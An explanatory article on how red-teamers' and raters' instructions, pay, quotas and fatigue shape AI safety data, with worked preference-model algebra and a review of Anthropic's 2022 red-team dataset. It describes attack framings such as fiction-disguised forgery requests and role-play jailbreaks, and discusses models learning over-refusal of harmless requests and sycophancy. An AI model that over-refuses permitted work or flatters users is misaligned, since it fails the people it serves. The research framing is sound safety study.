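# How red-teamer instructions, quotas and fatigue shape the safety data models learn from

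## How people's work becomes safety training data

Red-teaming an AI model means deliberately trying to make it produce harmful output, to find and fix its failures. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to the US military, which had some of its own people play the Soviet enemy in war games during the Cold War. Computer security borrowed the term for staged break-ins, and AI companies borrowed it from there. AI developers keep the adversarial prompts, the model's responses and people's judgments of those responses, and use this *safety data* to train and test later models for safe behaviour.

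Two jobs produce safety training data. A *red-teamer* writes attacks on a model, and a *rater* judges the model's responses, though one person may do both. Their written instructions, pace, pay and backgrounds can all affect the data. Some of them also see a great deal of disturbing material, which can affect it too. A model trained on the data can learn these effects.

### A forged sick note

In a hypothetical case, a developer wants its assistant to stop helping people with small forgeries. In its instruction sheet, the developer asks red-teamers to get the assistant's help in deceiving an employer and includes one sample attack, a request disguised as fiction. A red-teamer reads the sheet and writes a similar prompt, saying that she is working on a play and needs a realistic doctor's note that gets the hero off work on Monday.

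The model produces two responses. Response A is a complete note with a clinic's name and a signature line. In response B, the model declines to write a note that could pass for a real one and offers to write the scene around it. A rater with a different instruction sheet compares the two and marks A as more harmful. This recorded judgement is called a *harm label*. In other projects, the rater sees a single response and marks it harmful or harmless.

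The prompt, the two responses and the label make up one row of a dataset. The developer uses many such rows to train a *preference model*, which scores a response to a given prompt. Training adjusts the model until the responses that raters chose tend to score above the ones they rejected, and a wider gap means a more confident prediction of the rater's choice. The developer then trains the assistant further. The assistant answers many new prompts, the preference model scores the answers without a rater having to read them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Ideally, the assistant also learns to decline harmful requests it has never met, such as one for a forged landlord's reference. But it may also refuse a drama teacher who wants an obviously fake note as a stage prop. Refusing a request that the model could answer safely is called *over-refusal*.

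Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a similar process in its public notice on model training. The model generates several responses to a prompt, and human reviewers evaluate them for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. The company combines this with Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles. Other developers use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant directly on the recorded choices, without a separate preference model.

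The pipeline in *SURE* (2026) uses absolute scores instead of a comparison like the one in the sick-note example. Crowdworkers first correct or delete errors in a response, then score its safety against a written template, on a scale where 1 or more counts as safe. Language models then write more responses to match target scores, so the crowdworkers' judgment of what deserves a 1 can influence text that no crowdworker wrote.

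### When raters disagree

A second rater might shrug at the sick note. It is for a play, after all. Some projects therefore give the same item to several people and measure how far they agree. The raw percentage is misleading here, because two people who label at random will also agree some of the time. The usual measure of *inter-rater agreement*, *kappa*, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

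Suppose two raters label the same 100 responses and each calls 20 of them harmful. By chance alone, they would both label about 4 responses harmful (20% of 20%) and about 64 harmless (80% of 80%), so chance agreement is 68%. If they agree on 88 responses, kappa is (0.88 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.63. Kappa would be 1 if they agreed on every response and 0 if they agreed on only 68, even though 68% agreement sounds respectable.

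Published work often doesn't report how much annotators agreed. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites an earlier review of the major papers on training from human feedback, most of which had no agreement statistics in their methods sections. Without these statistics, readers cannot tell whether a preference model learned a shared standard of harm or an average of judgments from people who meant different things by "harm".

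*Guarding with Judgment* (2026), which deals with requests that contain images, uses one of the more careful labeling procedures. Two of five annotators label each item without seeing each other's decisions or any model's, and a language model labels it separately. If an item is disputed, a sixth person and a second language model each propose a resolution. The other three annotators, who have not yet seen the item, then vote without knowing which proposal came from the person and which from the model.

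### The same work, used again

The sick-note row can also train a harm classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers while the assistant is running. If the developer holds the prompt back from training, it can go into a test set and count towards the *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that a human or automatic judge counts as having produced harmful output. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on difficult requests from real use and from human red-teamers, and on jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) from earlier rounds of testing.

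Public datasets pass from team to team in this way, and each team makes its own selection. The experiments in *CHASE* (2026) start from BeaverTails, which has more than 330,000 prompt–response pairs with safety annotations. The researchers kept the prompts flagged "unsafe", found that many were opinions or statements with no request, and used a small language model to discard those. Then they drew 1,000 examples at random for training, so a worker's prompt could affect the model only if it passed all three steps.

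Human prompts also serve as seeds for *automated red-teaming*, in which a language model writes the attacks, following instructions that people wrote. One of the methods in *ARES* (2026) gives a language model a small set of hand-written prompts to imitate. A safety classifier judges the results, the successful attacks are added to the examples, and the process repeats. This can produce thousands of prompts from a handful. It is less clear whether it widens the *coverage* of the data, meaning the range of harms, topics and styles of attack, because each round imitates what worked in the last.

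Models that write red-teaming prompts receive instructions much like those given to people. *SSP-Bench* (2026) gives the attacking model existing red-teaming prompts and instructs it to write new ones on related harms. The new prompts must be direct, with no role-play or hypothetical framing, and shorter than 500 characters. A model that follows these instructions will never write, for example, a request for a sick note disguised as a play. When human workers copy patterns from their instructions and examples, those patterns become over-represented in the dataset. This is called *instruction bias*, and automation does not obviously avoid it.

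### Who does the work, and for whom

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues reviewed six red-teaming exercises and found three kinds of team: handpicked specialists, crowds, and language models. Human red-teamers also work under different arrangements. Employees know the systems and have secure jobs, but Gillespie and colleagues point out that they may be unable to refuse an assignment or discuss it publicly. Outside specialists cover fields such as national security or medicine, and sometimes receive software credits or prestige instead of money. Volunteers take part at events such as the 2023 DEF CON hacking conference, which drew more than 2,000 of them. Bug bounty programmes, such as those Anthropic runs through the platform HackerOne, reward outsiders who report flaws.

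Red-teamers also include crowdworkers, who pick up tasks on a platform, and contractors who work for data vendors. Gillespie and colleagues describe growing efforts to move red-teaming from employees to such vendors, often overseas. Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024) observe in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* that much of this labour is hard to study because non-disclosure agreements cover it.

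The developer contracts with a vendor to supply the data. The vendor typically finds and pays the workers, writes or passes on their guidelines, and reviews their submissions before the developer sees them. It may pay by the hour or at a *piece rate*, a sum for each completed item. It may also set a *quota*, a required number of items per hour or shift, sometimes called a throughput target.

The developer's requirements reach workers through this chain and may change along the way. Anthropic, for example, sets standards for worker wellbeing in its vendor contracts. The clause, reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, requires vendors to comply with minimum expectations and "consider implementing best practices". Guidelines can also originate with a vendor, so workers may be following rules that the developer has never read. When a document listing trusted and banned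 websites for Claude's trainers leaked from the vendor Surge AI, Anthropic said it had no knowledge of the list, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*. Surge AI had reportedly drawn it up independently.

### How much people still do

In the 2026 research papers, models do much of the bulk work, while people supply the starting material, the rules and the labels used to check the results. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) produces preference labels for DPO by applying a fixed set of written rules to recorded attributes of each prompt and response. It checks the prompt attributes against the most common answer among human raters. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) gives each test prompt its own machine-written scoring rubric. Trained annotators review the prompts and rubrics. They also label each response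 without seeing the rubric or any automated verdict, and their majority label is the gold standard.

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) uses models to produce the reference labels from long written definitions of each harm. It supports machine labelling partly by citing an older finding that strong language models agree with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other. But in a choice between two responses where each wins half the time, 80% agreement is a kappa of only 0.6 after correcting for chance. A model that matches people this well may also repeat the mistakes they share.

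Large developers use both people and models to produce safety data, in unknown proportions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 mentions workers from data platforms who do "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", as well as synthetic data from other models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that models may generate training examples for safety and other purposes, and that "OpenAI and our vendors create data". Neither document quantifies these sources. Automation has become routine in testing. OpenAI ran new rounds of automated red-teaming on Astra with its latest internal attacking models, alongside tests that used human attacks.

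Nobody outside these companies can say what fraction of their safety data was written or labelled by people. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on twelve questions about how they acquire data, including who produces new human data and under what instructions. The average score was 31%. Google and Meta each scored 33%, Anthropic 25% and OpenAI 8%. Anthropic called the details of its human and synthetic data sources proprietary, and Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists the answer to the question about instructions as "Not disclosed". That question covers what the developer tells its vendor, so even a full answer could leave out what the vendor tells the workers.

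Newer laws have not filled the gap. The law firm Goodwin (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic name only broad categories, such as human evaluators and synthetic data, in their disclosures under a California training-data law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the European Union's template for training summaries limits the required detail to protect trade secrets.

### Where working conditions enter

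People's working conditions matter even where models write most of the prompts, because the models take seeds, rules and reference labels from people. Those conditions can influence which prompts red-teamers write, which ones reviewers keep, and how raters label the results. The pipeline's design makes these effects possible, but only measurement can show how much each one matters.

Instructions affect the work of red-teamers, reviewers and raters. The sheet in the sick-note example gave a fictional framing as its sample, so a hundred red-teamers may submit requests framed as plays and novels, with hardly any posing as an urgent message from a personnel office. A reviewer with the same sheet recognises the plays as valid work and may reject an unusual submission that would have taught the model more. The raters' guidelines then determine whether a forged note inside a story counts as harmful.

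A red-teamer paid a piece rate has a good reason to reuse attacks that have already worked. In the crowd exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, people under time limits returned to risk areas where harmful output was easy to get, and harder areas may have gone untested. Quotas also put pressure on reviewers and raters. When rushed, reviewers will favour attacks that obviously succeeded, and raters may pass a response that opens with a polite refusal because they miss the usable template further down.

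Workers' backgrounds and training affect what they can think of and what they can recognise. A former personnel clerk knows which details make a sick note convincing, while a reviewer who does not know a regional insult may discard a prompt that depends on it. In the interviews behind *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), practitioners with a background in reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn by trial and reward, treated red-teaming as a problem of exploration. On labelling, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that prompts with the same dangerous content but different wording received harm ratings as much as 100 points apart. The paper attributes this to raters reacting to the surface of the text, and adds that people without technical knowledge may be unable to judge the real danger of material on subjects such as nuclear reactors.

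Red-teamers who work on violence or abuse have to read the disturbing responses they elicit. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which repeated exposure to such content psychologically harmed crowdworkers and content moderators. A distressed red-teamer might avoid the worst topics or write milder attacks, and when one quits, the team loses their experience. Reviewers might skip items they find too upsetting. A rater who has read hundreds of cruel messages could become numb to the next one or quicker to call it harmful, so even the direction of the effect on ratings is uncertain.

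## How errors in prompts and labels change the trained model

Instructions, quotas and fatigue can change an assistant only through the prompts and recorded rater choices in its training data. Some errors in that data largely cancel out during training, but others grow stronger, and collecting more labels of the same kind does not help.

### From choices to scores

Most preference models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

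$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-t)}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *A* and *B* are two responses to it, and *A ≻ B* means that a rater prefers A to B. The preference model's score for A is *r(x,A)*. The logistic function σ turns the difference between the two scores into the probability that a rater prefers A. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 for A gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2.2 gives about 0.9. Adding 10 to every score would leave these probabilities the same, because they depend only on the difference.

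Training fits scores to responses so that the recorded choices are likely. If raters choose a refusal over a forged sick note 90% of the time, the refusal's best-fitting score is about 2.2 higher. DPO uses the same formula, but its score for a response depends on how much more likely the assistant has become to write that response since training began.

### Random errors

Raters misclick, lose their place or mix up the two responses. Suppose they reverse a share *e* of their choices in this way, regardless of what the responses contain. If careful raters prefer a response with probability *p*, the data will show a preference of

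$$\tilde p = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

With *p* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.2, the observed preference is 0.74. The gap in scores shrinks from 2.2 to about 1.05, but the better response still scores higher as long as raters reverse fewer than half of their choices. The observed preference is now 24 percentage points above chance instead of 40, so the developer needs roughly 2.8 times as many labels to detect it with the same confidence. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves more generally that a model that predicts noisy choices well enough will, with high probability, also put responses in the order of their true scores.

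Random errors compound, though. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 20–30% of the choices in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, are unreliable. If 25% of choices are already reversed and rushed raters reverse another 20% at random, a response's margin over 50% shrinks to 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 of its original size. A response that should win 90% of comparisons would then win only 62%.

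### A shared shortcut

Take the drama teacher's request for a fake doctor's note. One response supplies a harmless stage prop and the other refuses. Suppose careful raters prefer the helpful response 60% of the time. Hurried raters may not read closely, and may follow the rule "the refusal is safer" instead. If a share *s* of judgements follows this shortcut, only the remaining 1 − *s* can favour the helpful response:

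$$\tilde p = 0.6\,(1-s)$$

When a tenth of judgements follow the shortcut (*s* = 0.1), the helpful response still wins 54% of the time. At one sixth the two responses tie, and above that the refusal gets the higher score. At a quarter, the helpful response wins only 45% of the time, whereas reversing a quarter of the choices at random would have left it ahead with 55%.

For any careful preference *p* above one half, the order reverses once *s*, the share of judgements made with the shortcut, exceeds 1 − 1/(2*p*). In a clear case with *p* = 0.9, the order holds with the shortcut in up to 44% of judgements. Close calls reverse at a smaller *s*, and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones are often close calls.

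When the assistant is then trained on these scores, the change can grow. A penalty discourages the assistant from moving far from its starting behaviour. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use a standard result for the ideal end point of this process, in which the odds of one response against another are

$$\text{final odds} = \text{starting odds} \times \exp\left(\frac{\text{score difference}}{\lambda}\right)$$

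where λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the assistant starts out equally likely to help the teacher or refuse, and take λ = 0.2 for illustration. With careful labels, the helpful response leads by 0.41 and the assistant ends up giving it 88% of the time. When a quarter of judgements follow the shortcut, it trails by 0.20 and appears 27% of the time. A drop of 15 points in the labels has become a drop of 61 points in behaviour. If the preference model also gives refusals higher scores on other harmless prompts, the assistant will over-refuse there too.

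Collecting more labels would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong preference. Inter-rater agreement checks don't catch the problem either, because raters who share a shortcut agree with each other. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk developed their argument for raters under prolonged distress, and their numbers are illustrative, but the same algebra applies to any shared habit.

A label records which response the rater preferred but not why, as *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out, so the preference model learns from a shortcut in the same way as from a considered judgement. The researchers fitted an interpretable scoring model to choices that a language model had made under Anthropic's written constitution for Claude. The constitution discourages sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, yet the fitted model rewarded it. As one remedy, they tried preventing undesirable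 traits from raising a score, but this works only for traits that someone has thought to list.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested how preference-model scores affect an assistant's behaviour. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public preference models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. The researchers then had an assistant write several responses to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As they increased the number of responses to choose from, the selected response agreed with the user more often on those prompts and less often on the others. The score gap therefore predicted whether selection would increase or reduce agreement, although the experiment did not establish that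 raters had caused the gap.

### Raters who disagree

Careful raters can also disagree with each other. Suppose one of two responses contains a word that most raters find funny and others know as an insult. In a pool of 100 raters, 70 belong to a group that prefers this response 80% of the time, and 30 belong to a group that prefers it 10% of the time. The pooled preference is

$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.59$$

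so the response with the insult gets the higher score. With 50 raters from each group, the figure would be 0.45 and the order would reverse. The tipping point is a pool with about 57% of its raters from the first group. No rater has changed their mind between these cases, so the vendor's recruitment has decided what the model learns.

Neither group is close to 59%, but the figure also looks like a mild preference among slightly divided raters. Majority voting hides the division further. If five raters drawn at random from the first pool vote on each such pair, the response with the insult wins the majority in about 67% of pairs.

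However, the majority does not always prevail across a whole class of prompts. Shapira and colleagues show that a few very lopsided pairs can outweigh many mild ones. Suppose raters prefer the refusal 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. The refusal scores 0.41 higher in each of the nine pairs and 4.6 lower in the tenth, so the helpful responses score slightly higher on average.

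### Prompts that nobody wrote

A dataset can have a hundred contributors and still mostly reflect the ideas of a few. The *effective number of contributors* accounts for this:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i q_i^2}$$

where *q<sub>i</sub>* is the share of the prompts that person *i* wrote. If 100 red-teamers each write 1% of the attacks, the result is 100. Now suppose five fast workers write 10% each and the other 95 split the remaining half equally. The squared shares add up to 0.05 + 0.0026, and the effective number is 19. Ecologists use the same formula to measure the diversity of species.

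The formula also works for styles of attack. If 80% of the prompts frame the request as a play and four other framings have 5% each, the dataset has an effective number of about 1.5 framings. Counting contributors alone would not reveal this, since all 19 may have copied the same example from the instruction sheet.

Raters who share conditions also contribute less independent information than the same number of unconnected raters. In an illustration by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters working in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgements of raters in the same cluster, provide about as much independent information as 48 unconnected raters. Nobody has measured the real correlation among people who do this work.

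Accurate labels cannot make up for missing prompts. Training adds up errors only over the examples in the dataset, so a prompt that nobody wrote has no effect on the total. If no prompt in the data imitates an urgent message from a personnel office, two preference models could fit every tactic in the data equally well and still score responses to such a message differently.

Even when every label is correct, a model may learn to over-refuse if its training data lacks harmless prompts. For example, if every request for a doctor's note in the data is a real attempt at forgery, the model may learn that the words "doctor's note" call for a refusal. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested a remedy by adding harmless prompts close to the boundary of what the model should refuse. On similar harmless prompts held back from training, over-refusal fell from 33% to 4%, but refusal on the harmful side of the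 boundary also fell, from 92% to 88%. Training data with controlled prompt lengths also produced more reliable refusals of the political requests the model was meant to decline, especially requests of two to eight words.

Some developers use their data to train models to answer safe prompts rather than refuse them. The training set described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an Nvidia model, pairs each safe prompt with a preferred response that is safe and helpful and a rejected response that is a deliberately produced refusal.

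Preference data from ordinary conversation can also weaken existing safeguards. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), researchers used DPO to train versions of a model on choices from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers. Refusals on three sets of safety test prompts fell by an average of 9 percentage points in one version and 7 in another, which had seen safety-related text late in its initial training. The result does not show how much of the drop came from missing safety prompts and how much from undesirable labels, because some visitors may have preferred answers that a safety rater would have rejected.

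### Experiments with deliberate errors

Preference models trained on randomly corrupted labels often behave much as the formula for random errors predicts. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a preference model on seven-level ratings, from strongly favouring one response to strongly favouring the other, and replaced some of the ratings with random ones. With half of them replaced, accuracy fell only from 90% to 88% on safety comparisons, but from 80% to 62% on reasoning. With 75% replaced, safety accuracy fell to 74%. A random rating often favours the right response by chance, so replacing half of the ratings reverses only about 21% of clear preferences. The researchers did not go on to train an assistant.

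Zhang, Jing and colleagues reversed choices and saw larger losses. With 40% of choices reversed, accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF comparisons fell from 68% to 60%. The accuracy of a model trained on a more carefully curated dataset fell further, from 84% to 61% on an outside test. According to the formula, the better response should still score higher in both cases. In a finite dataset, however, errors can obscure the reduced margin between two close responses.

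Results for trained assistants vary far more. In the same study, an assistant trained with DPO won 71% of comparisons on harmlessness prompts with the original labels and 69.5% with 20% of the labels reversed. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a small model with DPO on HH_Golden, a variant of Anthropic's data with a wide quality gap between responses, and on UltraFeedback, a general-purpose dataset. They measured how accurately the model ranked uncorrupted pairs and how often an AI judge preferred its answers to those of the same model before preference training. They found a collapse with one dataset and little lasting change with the other.

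| Choices reversed | HH_Golden: ranking accuracy | HH_Golden: win rate | UltraFeedback: ranking accuracy | UltraFeedback: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 87.0% | 68.2% | 67.0% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 34.1% | 61.8% | 60.1% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 30.0% | 58.6% | 56.4% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 21.1% | 55.4% | 64.7% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 26.9% | 51.9% | 64.4% |

With a tenth of the preference choices reversed, the model trained on HH_Golden still ranked 93.5% of pairs correctly, but its own answers were worse than before preference training. The model trained on UltraFeedback kept giving about equally good answers, even though its ranking accuracy fell almost to chance. A developer who checked only ranking accuracy would have misjudged both models.

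The formula fails here for several reasons. It describes the average of many judgements on a pair, but most datasets have only one judgement per pair. The best fit to a single choice is an unlimited gap in scores, so DPO keeps pushing the model towards the chosen response even when the choice was a mistake. Xu and colleagues add that the damage is worse when preferred and rejected responses differ clearly in kind, as they do in HH_Golden. The errors they studied were also not purely random, since the chance of a reversal depended on features such as response length.

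The effect of label errors also depends on which pairs are mislabelled. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments where simulated agents learned control tasks from comparisons of their behaviour. With 10% of comparisons wrong, agents scored an average of 918 under one pattern of errors and 326 under another. In a different test, a small vision-language model rated the behaviour and got 46% of comparisons wrong. The agent still learned the task, but it failed when the same share of errors was spread uniformly. These agents are very different from chat assistants, but the results suggest that a dataset shouldn't be judged by its error rate alone.

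Developers can use training methods designed to tolerate wrong labels. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compared six of them on a small model after swapping up to 30% of choices. With 30% swapped, four of the methods produced assistants that won fewer than 40% of comparisons against one trained with ordinary DPO on clean data. The other two, including the paper's own, stayed above 50%. The paper's method is designed to find labels that contradict what the model has learned so far, and it can reverse their effect. It should be much less useful when many labellers take the same shortcut, because the careful judgements would then look like the errors.

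Even a correct choice can have side effects that the formula leaves out, because the assistant learns from the wording of the preferred response. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes first using human-written refusals as the preferred responses to unsafe requests, which inflated the refusal rate and made the model lose other abilities. Refusals that the model wrote in response to an instruction did not have these effects. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models trained on explanations of why a request was unsafe wrongly refused fewer harmless prompts than models trained on statements of refusal. The difference persisted as the safety data grew from 256 to 2,048 examples.

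*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* comes closest to testing the over-refusal calculation. It trained the same model on 465 pairs under two sets of machine-made labels, which disagreed on 65 pairs. The model refused 41% of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts under one set and 44% under the other. A second comparison used 443 of the pairs, with labels that disagreed on 93 of them, and the gap widened to about 5 points. Refusals of toxic prompts stayed near 85% throughout. This fits the idea that changes in labels affect borderline requests before clear ones, although nobody knows which set of labels was more accurate. None of these experiments added a one-sided preference for refusals and then measured over-refusal, so the calculated threshold of one sixth remains untested on a trained assistant.

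## What published red-team datasets show

Developers have released little of their red-teaming data, and even less about the people who wrote it. The fullest public record is still the set of 38,961 attacks that Anthropic released in August 2022. The accompanying paper, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022), describes the workers' instructions, pay and backgrounds in unusual detail. The workers wrote the attacks between November 2021 and June 2022, before ChatGPT existed, against models far weaker than today's. The dataset is therefore outdated as a guide to which attacks work now, but it is useful here because it records what people produced under known working conditions.

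### Anthropic's task

Anthropic hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through the freelance marketplace Upwork. It instructed them to "make the AI behave badly" and get it to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". It also gave them a short list of example topics and asked them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and stick to one topic per attack.

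A worker first wrote a sentence or so about the planned attack, then chatted with a model for about four turns. At each turn, the interface showed two model responses and the worker picked the more harmful one. At the end, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. One task consisted of five such conversations, usually each on a different topic. Ganguli and colleagues left the meaning of "harmful" to each worker's judgement because they thought the concept too complex and subjective to define.

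The workers didn't know which of twelve models they were attacking. Almost half of the attacks (17,739) targeted a single model, because Anthropic needed those comparisons to train a preference model for harmlessness. That need partly shaped the dataset, which leans towards what people tried on that one model.

### Fifty people and a template

About 50 people wrote about 80% of the attacks. The effective number of contributors is therefore at most about 77, which assumes those 50 wrote equal shares. Ganguli and colleagues found that prolific or unusually skilled workers had not distorted their main findings, which compare how vulnerable different models are to attack. That check doesn't cover the variety of attacks, which a few people's habits could narrow without changing the ranking of the models.

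Only 115 of the 324 red-teamers answered a demographic survey. Of those, 82% were white, about two thirds had a college degree, one was Hispanic and none were under 25. Anthropic collected the answers anonymously, so it could not link them to attacks, and it is unknown whether the 115 include the 50 people who did most of the writing.

Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. They could finish at least two sets an hour, so they earned at least California's minimum wage of $15. Someone who finished four sets in an hour would have made $30 to $38. The Upwork freelancers earned $20 an hour however many conversations they finished.

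Some workers filled their sets quickly by reusing a template. They asked the model for an insult aimed at a particular group and starting with a particular letter, then changed the group or the letter and asked again. With 20 groups and 26 letters, one template would produce 520 attacks. Ganguli and colleagues blame Mechanical Turk's piece rates. This is plausible, but they did not count the template attacks or report whether hourly workers wrote fewer of them.

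Before designing the task, the researchers interviewed people who had managed the safety of workers exposed to harmful content at large technology companies. These professionals recommended paying for time rather than quotas, because strict quotas add to the stress of the material itself. Anthropic followed this advice in a later task, paying Upwork freelancers at least $20 an hour to review finished attacks. The Mechanical Turk workers who wrote most of the attacks were still paid per set, a difference Anthropic attributed to what each platform made possible. The advice was meant to protect workers' wellbeing, but if the researchers are right about the templates, following it throughout might also have improved the data.

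In a sister paper from the company, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on platforms such as Upwork, where they could pay by the hour. Mechanical Turk workers were much faster and supplied about 80% of the data. Here too, roughly 20 people did about 80% of the work, which caps the effective number of contributors at about 31, no matter how many others took part.

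### Attacks that nobody wrote

Ganguli and colleagues found no requests for help with malicious programs among the nearly 39,000 attacks, although the models had been trained partly on Python code and could presumably have helped. They write that they could have mentioned code in the instructions but chose to be less prescriptive to avoid discouraging creativity. They also suggest that more workers with technical expertise might have thought of such attacks unprompted.

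Anthropic staff, testing the models informally, found a successful kind of attack that is missing from the released data. They asked a model to play a malevolent character, and it produced the harmful material that such a character would. Role-play later became one of the most familiar ways to get round a model's safeguards. Several hundred red-teamers did not supply this technique, even though they had an open brief and a financial incentive to succeed. This gap is more revealing than the one about code, because role-play attacks needed no special knowledge.

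The task was also short. Most conversations ended within four turns, so attacks that build gradually over twenty or thirty messages had little chance of appearing. Other developers' instructions set similar limits. *LaMDA* (2022) reproduces the written rules for adversarial testers of Google's chatbot of the same name, from the same period. Testers had to try to provoke an unsafe reply at every exchange. They stopped after five exchanges if they had received an unsafe reply by then, and after ten if they had received none. An attack that started innocently and built slowly would come close to breaking the rule about every exchange.

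Anthropic also let its workers avoid any subject they found upsetting. The instructions warned them about the material and encouraged them to stay within their own tolerance for risk. This was meant to protect them, but it may also have led to fewer attacks involving the most serious subjects. Reviewers later tagged a random sample of 1,000 attacks by topic, giving each attack up to two of 20 tags. The most common tags were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent wrongdoing such as lying and cheating, and bullying. Child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation and terrorism were among the less common ones.

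Free choice of topic may explain why some topics are rare, but other explanations fit the same counts. Workers were told to elicit obnoxious and offensive output, which may have steered them towards insults. Insults are also easier to think of and quicker to write than a conversation about trafficking. With only two tags available, a reviewer might have tagged an attack about terrorism as violence. Reviewers could also preview and skip transcripts, which is a sensible protection, but if they skipped the worst ones more often, the tags would undercount them. Separating these explanations would require giving one group of workers a free choice and assigning topics to another.

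There is only partial evidence on whether the protections worked. Reviewers rated how the task made them feel on a scale from 0 to 4, averaging 0.31 for "upset" and 1.73 for "attentive". Some wrote that the work was fun. But the survey was optional, research staff sent it out by hand, and the 49 responses came from 15 people. All 15 were Upwork reviewers who shared a chat channel and had regular contact with the researchers. Ganguli and colleagues report that the red-teamers also enjoyed the work, but give no comparable ratings.

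### Different definitions of harm

The review task also measured how far people agreed on what counts as a successful attack. Three reviewers rated each of the 1,000 sampled attacks on the same 0-to-4 scale that the red-teamers had used to rate their own attacks. Fleiss's kappa across all four ratings, including the red-teamer's, was 0.32. It was low partly because Fleiss's kappa treats a 3 against a 4 as a complete disagreement, just like a 0 against a 4. When the researchers reduced the ratings to success (3 or 4) and failure, kappa rose to 0.49, and without the red-teamer's own rating it reached 0.55. Red-teamers seem to have judged their own attacks a little differently from the reviewers, perhaps because they knew what they had been trying to get.

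Raters can agree much more closely when the question is narrower. For *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of whether models refuse unsafe requests, six annotators sorted the same 100 responses into refusals and compliance, with an average pairwise kappa of about 0.9. Clearer instructions explain at most part of the difference, because the question is also easier. Anyone can see whether a model declined to write a forged sick note, but judging whether the note is harmful depends on what the reader knows and objects to. Ganguli and colleagues similarly note that when an attack asks for dangerous technical instructions, crowdworkers may not know whether the answer would work.

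For an earlier Facebook AI Research dataset, described in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers to chat naturally with a bot while goading it into unsafe replies. After each reply, the worker guessed what share of the population would find it unsafe: almost nobody, under 10%, under half or more than half. Three other people then checked the labels. Workers were judging how other people would react rather than giving their own opinions, but their guesses still depended on their backgrounds, and all the annotators spoke English.

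Bot-Adversarial Dialogue has 5,784 conversations of about 14 messages each. Workers relied heavily on hate speech and personal attacks, and in more than 42% of the conversations they sent at least three unsafe or inappropriate messages. This style of attack tests whether a bot will join in with abuse, but barely tests how it handles requests that a polite person with bad intentions might make.

Xu and colleagues used the conversations to train a classifier that makes the bot change the subject when a message or reply looks unsafe. On test conversations from the same collection, raters found 94.4% of replies acceptable with the new classifier, compared with 87.2% with an older one and 55% with none. However, the test attacks came from workers doing the same task under the same instructions. A kind of attack missing from the training set would probably be missing from the test as well, so any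 failure to catch it would not lower the score.

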